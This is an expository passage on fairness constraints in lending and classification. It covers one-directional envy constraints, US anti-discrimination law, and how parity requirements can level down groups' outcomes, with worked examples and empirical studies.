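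### Protecting one group from envy

A designer who wants to protect a particular group G can require group envy-freeness in one direction only, so that G must not envy group H. If everyone wants a loan and values it at 1, the condition is

selection rate of G ≥ selection rate of H.

If G is a minority, this constraint guarantees that it does at least as well as the majority, with no limit on how much better it does. A bank that approved every minority applicant and no majority applicants would satisfy it. Unlike preferred treatment and preferred impact, the constraint favours a named group by design.

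The effect of a benefit test depends on what counts as a benefit. In the lending population, a regulator trying to protect group 1 would find a violation if it compared selection rates, but not if it compared true positive rates.

Hossain and colleagues suggest one-directional constraints for a different purpose. They argue that qualified people may deserve treatment at least as good as unqualified people get, but that unqualified people need no matching guarantee. A designer could apply this across groups, for example by requiring that qualified members of a minority do at least as well as unqualified members of the majority. COMPAS meets this weak requirement. It labelled 55.1% of African American defendants who did not reoffend as low risk, compared with 47.7% of white defendants who did reoffend, a small margin for two groups that behaved so differently.

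### US law on hiring and lending

Under US law on hiring and lending, the main question is whether a decision maker used group membership, not whether each group prefers its own rule. The hiring provisions in the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2. Unlawful employment practices* (1995) forbid employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

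Congress added this ban in 1991 to stop "race norming", which converted test scores into ranks within each racial group. An employer that accepts the top fifth of each group selects from every group at the same rate, so race norming was a way to reach demographic parity. If a hiring classifier's score counts as an employment test, the ban also covers using separate cut-offs for each race or sex to reach equal opportunity.

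Under the disparate-impact test in the same provisions, an employer whose hiring practice disproportionately excludes a group has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. But the provisions do not require an employer to give a group preferential treatment because its share of the workforce is too small. The Supreme Court had made a similar distinction in 1971, when it established the effects test. The ruling, reproduced in NAACP LDF's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co. Decision*, holds that Congress banned discriminatory preference for "any group, minority or majority".

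The CFPB regulation bars lenders from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless other law permits it. Separate lending rules for men and women are therefore generally illegal, even if each group prefers its own.

Age is an exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age if it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. This rule resembles a one-directional envy constraint, but it applies to the points an applicant receives for age, not to approval rates. Lenders may also use separate scorecards for different age groups, such as one for people under 30 and another for everyone else.

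Special purpose credit programmes used to let lenders openly favour disadvantaged racial groups. According to Rouzer, they helped lenders address documented racial disparities. A rule the CFPB issued on 22 April 2026 stopped lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes (*12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

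The same rule reverses the agency's position on disparate impact. The reversal followed an April 2025 executive order requiring agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that the National Urban League's lawsuit is the second challenge to the rule.

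A lender's policy may be unlawful even if its decision rule leaves out race. The regulation prohibits neutral-looking criteria that stand in for a protected characteristic if the lender intends them to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that chose its criteria to raise a minority's approval rate could fall under this ban.

The CFPB's April rule left disparate-impact claims against mortgage lenders available under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the state rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, as Romero reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's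 new disparate-impact rule* (2026).

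## Whether enforcing equal rates can leave a group worse off

Regulators usually require equal rates to help a group that is doing badly, but a lender will comply in the cheapest way, which sometimes means refusing people it used to approve. Ben-Porat and colleagues show how this can happen under equal opportunity, using the lending population described earlier.

### Equal opportunity by refusing good borrowers

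Without constraints, the bank approves 150 of group 0's 175 good borrowers and all 100 of group 1's. It can equalise the true positive rates by raising group 0's or lowering group 1's.

To raise group 0's rate, the bank has to lend to type C applicants, only a quarter of whom would repay. Raising the rate by one percentage point takes seven of these loans and costs the bank 8.75. To lower group 1's rate by a point, it has to turn away one good borrower, which costs 1.

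| Policy | Loans in group 0 | Loans in group 1 | True positive rates | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 200 | 100 | 6/7 and 1 | 150 |
| Lend to all of type C in group 0 | 300 | 100 | 1 and 1 | 25 |
| Refuse one in seven good borrowers in group 1 | 200 | about 86 | 6/7 and 6/7 | about 136 |

The bank therefore chooses the last policy. Group 1's selection rate falls from 1/3 to 2/7, though it was already only half of group 0's, and nobody in group 0 gains a loan. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without making anyone better off. Here group 1 is better off by true positive rate but worse off by selection rate. Demographic parity would level down too, because the cheapest way to equalise selection rates takes 100 loans from group 0 and gives none to group 1.

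Liu, Dean and colleagues had already proved a general version of this result for lenders that use score cut-offs, in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Equal opportunity lowers a group's selection rate if, without the constraint, the group has the lower selection rate but the higher true positive rate. They trace this pattern to high inequality within the group. Group 1 is an extreme case because its members are either certain to repay or certain to default.

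### When equalising helps the group that is behind

Ben-Porat and colleagues explain the harm as a mismatch between the utilities the regulator assumes and the ones people have. Equal opportunity assumes that only repaid loans are worth anything, which puts group 0 behind. In the example, applicants value every loan equally, which puts group 1 behind. Their Theorem 4 states that if the assumed and real utilities agree on which group is behind, equalising the assumed utilities cannot make that group worse off. The proof has four steps:

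1. For each group, find the most profit the bank can make at each level of average assumed utility. This profit rises to a peak at the level the bank would choose without constraints, then falls.
2. The constraint forces both groups to the same level. If that level were below both peaks, the bank could earn more by raising it, and if it were above both, by lowering it. The bank therefore settles somewhere between the peaks.
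3. The group that was behind moves up or stays where it was. The bank raises the group's level by relaxing its standard, so everyone it already approved in that group keeps their loan.
4. The extra loans can only add to the group's real utility, provided that no type of applicant is worse off on average with a loan.

The theorem guarantees only that the group that is behind will not be made worse off, and that group may not gain anything. In the example, equal opportunity leaves group 0 where it was and gives group 1 fewer loans, so a regulator whose assumptions were all correct could still cause levelling down.

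A regulator can rank the groups correctly using approximate utilities. If each assumed utility is within a factor α of the real one, the ranking is reliable when one group's assumed average is more than α² times the other's. The bank's selection rates differ by a factor of two, so a regulator that values every loan at 1 can misjudge each loan's utility by a factor of up to about 1.4 and still rank the groups correctly.

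The condition in step 4 matters more. Ben-Porat and colleagues justify it by arguing that people who expect to lose from a loan would not apply. They write that their results hold without it, but the theorem can then fail. Suppose a bank approves 90% of a large group and 50% of a small one, and all of these borrowers repay. The small group's next-best applicants each have a 50% chance of repaying. If a repaid loan is worth 1 to a borrower and a default is worth −2, average utility is 0.9 in the large group and 0.5 in the small one. The small group is behind whether the regulator counts loans or utility. To meet demographic parity, the bank lends to another 40% of the small group, because turning away safe customers in the large group would cost more. Each new loan is worth −0.5 on average to the borrower, so the small group's average utility falls to 0.3.

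### Loans that lower a group's credit scores

Liu and colleagues study this kind of harm by following what happens to borrowers after the decision. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. For a group whose members have scores x, the average change is

Δμ = sum over x of π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is their chance of approval and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for those who get a loan. A policy causes active harm if Δμ is negative. It causes relative harm if Δμ is lower than it would be under the policy that maximises the bank's profit.

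For example, suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting takes away 100. In a group of 100 applicants, 30 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 40 have a 40% chance. A loan would change their scores by an average of +35, +5 and −40 points, respectively. The bank breaks even on applicants with an 80% chance of repaying, so without constraints it lends only to the first 30.

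| Share of the group approved, safest first | Average change in score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +10.5 | The bank's own choice |
| 60% | +12 | Best for the group |
| 80% | +4 | Relative harm |
| 95% | −2 | Active harm |

The bank is stricter here than the borrowers' interests require. Liu and colleagues assume this is generally true, because a default costs a lender the sum it lent, while a repaid loan earns only interest. Under that assumption, a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score.

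Parity can also make the bank approve too many people in the disadvantaged group. If that group is small and the bank would approve 80% of a much larger group, demographic parity brings the small group's rate close to 80%. Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can cause relative or active harm in this way when the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population. Neither criterion is always safer. If the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that the disadvantaged group's is shifted downwards, and repayment rises steadily with the score, equal opportunity leads the bank to approve fewer people in that group than demographic parity does, and can avoid active harm that demographic parity causes. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (2022), which reviews the model, also identifies demographic parity as the greater risk.

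Parity can also help the group in the same model. In the example, raising the approval rate from 30% to 60% benefits the group, and any rate up to about 64% is at least as good for it as the bank's own choice. If the bank underestimates the group's scores, it lends less than would be profitable, so parity can help over a wider range of approval rates.

The model also leaves out some of the harm of refusing a loan. In the model, people who do not get a loan keep the same credit score on average, so turning away someone who needed the money does them no direct harm. A credit score is a narrow measure of welfare, since a family may value a loan that prevents an eviction even if they later default.

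Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could instead maximise the disadvantaged group's average change in score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would lend to 60% of the group if the limit allowed. Like preferred impact, this policy ignores the other group's results, but it requires an accurate prediction of how a loan affects each borrower.

### Stricter constraints that cost both groups

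Enforcing parity can also reduce approvals in both groups. Suppose a lender uses one cut-off for everyone and approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. If raising the cut-off lowers these rates to 25% and 20%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, but both groups get fewer loans.

Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that training a classifier under a fairness constraint can leave a group worse off. They measure a group's welfare by its selection rate. Their classifier is a support vector machine, which separates accepted from rejected applicants with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The constraint caps the covariance between people's group membership and their position relative to the line. Zafar and colleagues introduced this cap as a stand-in for requiring equal selection rates.

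As the cap tightens, the line moves. At first it may not cross anyone, so nobody's decision changes, but the decision maker's training loss still rises. If the line moves far enough, it crosses someone. If that person loses approval and nobody gains it, their group is worse off, the other group is no better off and the decision maker's loss has risen again. When Hu and Chen tightened the cap on the Adult income data, the approval rates of men and women went up and down, and some stricter settings were worse for everyone than looser ones.

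A decision maker who always prefers the smaller gap therefore violates the Pareto principle, which requires choosing an option that everyone prefers. This does not contradict Theorem 4, because Ben-Porat and colleagues constrain the groups' average utilities directly and let the bank use group membership, while Hu and Chen use an approximate constraint and a single rule for everyone. Hu and Chen's result is a reason to compare each group's approval rate at several levels of strictness instead of choosing the level with the smallest gap.

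### Why fairness methods level down

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is the usual result of enforcing parity while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Parity requires two rates to be equal but allows them to be equal at any level, so the method picks the level that loses the least accuracy. Changing the decisions the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain some of these. The method therefore approves more borderline people in the group with the lower rate and refuses more of them in the group with the higher rate, until the two rates are equal. Ben-Porat and colleagues' bank settles between the two peaks for the same reason.

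Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in two widely used free software packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult data, with more detailed decision trees, and equalised selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the better-off group's rate fell and the other group's rose. A method from IBM's package had the same effect on credit data. Users can easily miss the losses because fairness reports often give only the gap between the groups' rates.

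By the stricter definition used above, these are not cases of levelling down, because the worse-off group gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues use the term for any loss to one group that the other's gain does not require. They illustrate this with a lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers in black patients than in white patients. A hospital can lower the risk level at which it flags black patients and find more of their cancers, accepting more false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this only means missing more cancers.

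They propose replacing parity with a minimum rate for every group:

B_a(f) ≥ m for every group a,

where B_a(f) is again the benefit that group a gets from classifier f. The decision maker gains nothing towards this requirement by lowering any group's rate. The condition is the same as preferred impact when the reference policy gives every group the rate m. It therefore also leaves someone to choose m, and a low enough minimum has no effect.

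On the Adult data, they compared standard demographic parity with two ways of levelling up:

| Rule | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Rises | Falls to meet it | Lower than without constraints, including for men |
| Full levelling up | Rises to men's original rate | Unchanged | Lowest of the three |
| Partial levelling up | Rises as far as under demographic parity | Unchanged | Highest of the three |

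Partial levelling up gives women the same selection rate as demographic parity does, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Men's loss under parity therefore closed the gap without otherwise benefiting women. Mittelstadt and colleagues plotted how these rates change using training data to keep the plots clear, so the plots are better evidence of how the methods choose a classifier than of how it would perform on new people.

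The comparison also assumes that favourable decisions are not limited, for example by a fixed number of loans or scans. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier usually has no information about such limits.

### How often groups lose

Recent measurements suggest that the answer depends on the method, the type of data and what counts as a loss. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 32 prediction tasks built from tables of personal records, such as the Adult and COMPAS data. They ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times and counted statistically significant changes in each group's rates.

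| Change | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate rose | 7.4% of cases | 64.1% |
| Selection rate fell | 52.0% | 3.1% |
| True positive rate rose | 7.4% | 55.5% |
| True positive rate fell | 50.8% | 4.3% |

Most methods moved benefits from one group to the other, and the unprivileged group rarely lost. But the method that adjusts predictions to equalise error rates lowered the privileged group's true positive rate in 19 of the 32 tasks and raised the unprivileged group's in only 14. In at least five tasks, the privileged group lost and the unprivileged group had no significant gain.

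*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) is more critical of a similar method, which chooses cut-offs to satisfy equalized odds. In 94.2% of the cases where this method appeared to improve fairness, it also worsened a gap or the worst-off group's result, compared with 36.2% and 29.6% for two methods that changed the training data. The equalized-odds method also lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, with a similar loss in every subgroup. Equalized odds is especially prone to such losses because the least informative scores limit performance for every group, as in Hardt and colleagues' credit-score study.

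Earlier studies of image and language classifiers found that fairness methods often made results worse without helping the worst-off group. Chen and colleagues cite Zietlow and colleagues' explanation for image classifiers, that large models can fit their training data almost perfectly, so a model may satisfy the constraint in training but perform worse for everyone on new data. The models Chen and colleagues tested, by contrast, made errors on about 9% of the training records, and the methods' effects on each group carried over to new people.

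Levelling down has also occurred in practice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to reduce differences in who sees certain ads. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require Meta to maintain the number of views.

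### Who pays for equality

Defenders of parity can reply that these harms come from letting the decision maker choose how to comply. Baumann tested a remedy in simulations of ad delivery. When competition from other ads was strong, equalising the groups' exposure led the platform to show important ads to fewer people. Requiring the platform to show those ads as many times as before prevented this levelling down and shifted the burden from users to the platform.

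The same remedy would do less in the lending population, because a limit on the total does not protect each group. If the bank had to satisfy equal opportunity and still make 300 loans, its cheapest policy would approve 7/8 of good borrowers in each group. Group 1 would still lose 12 or 13 loans, all of which would have been repaid. Group 0 would gain the same number, and about nine of its new borrowers would default.

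The regulator could also forbid the bank from lowering either group's true positive rate. The bank would then have to approve everyone in group 0, and its profit would fall from 150 to 25. Of the 100 new borrowers, 75 would default. If repaying adds 50 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 100, the average score change in group 0 would go from a gain of about 8 points to a loss of 12.5. Levelling up can therefore cause the harm that Liu and colleagues describe, unless the bank first finds a better way to tell which type C applicants would repay.

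Levelling up is easier if the regulator accepts a remaining gap. Chen and colleagues applied the best-performing method in their study only to the unprivileged group and left the other group's decisions unchanged. The unprivileged group did as well as when they applied the method to everyone, and accuracy was about the same. The overall selection rate was higher by only one person in 100, but the gap in selection rates was significantly wider in half of the tasks.

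### Equality as an aim in itself

Whether such a gap is acceptable depends on why equality matters. Strict egalitarians hold that equality is good in itself, even when it benefits no one. Critics reply that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for no one, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they can say that levelling down improves a situation in one respect and still reject it because the loss of welfare outweighs the gain in equality. Hu and Chen also accept some reasons to limit inequality that a count of benefits leaves out.

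Mittelstadt and colleagues use examples from legal history to show that withdrawing a benefit from everyone can have opposite meanings. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black residents gained no access to a pool, and the closure showed that the city preferred having no public pools to sharing them. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The county intended the suspension to be temporary and to speed up equal access, and many gay and lesbian residents supported it. A developer could similarly hold back a classifier that works well for only one group until it works for the others, though using software to equalise rates automatically serves no such purpose.

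Equality can also have practical value when people compete for something scarce. Suppose a university admits 20% of applicants from each of two groups of 1,000, and employers then hire 100 of its graduates at random. Each group can expect 50 jobs. If the university raises the admission rates to 25% and 40%, both groups gain admissions, but the first group now makes up only 250 of the 650 graduates and can expect about 38 jobs. A test that compares each group only with its own past admissions would not detect this loss, while demographic parity would have prevented it. Cancer screening involves no such competition when there are enough scans for everyone, so missing a white patient's tumour does not help a black patient.
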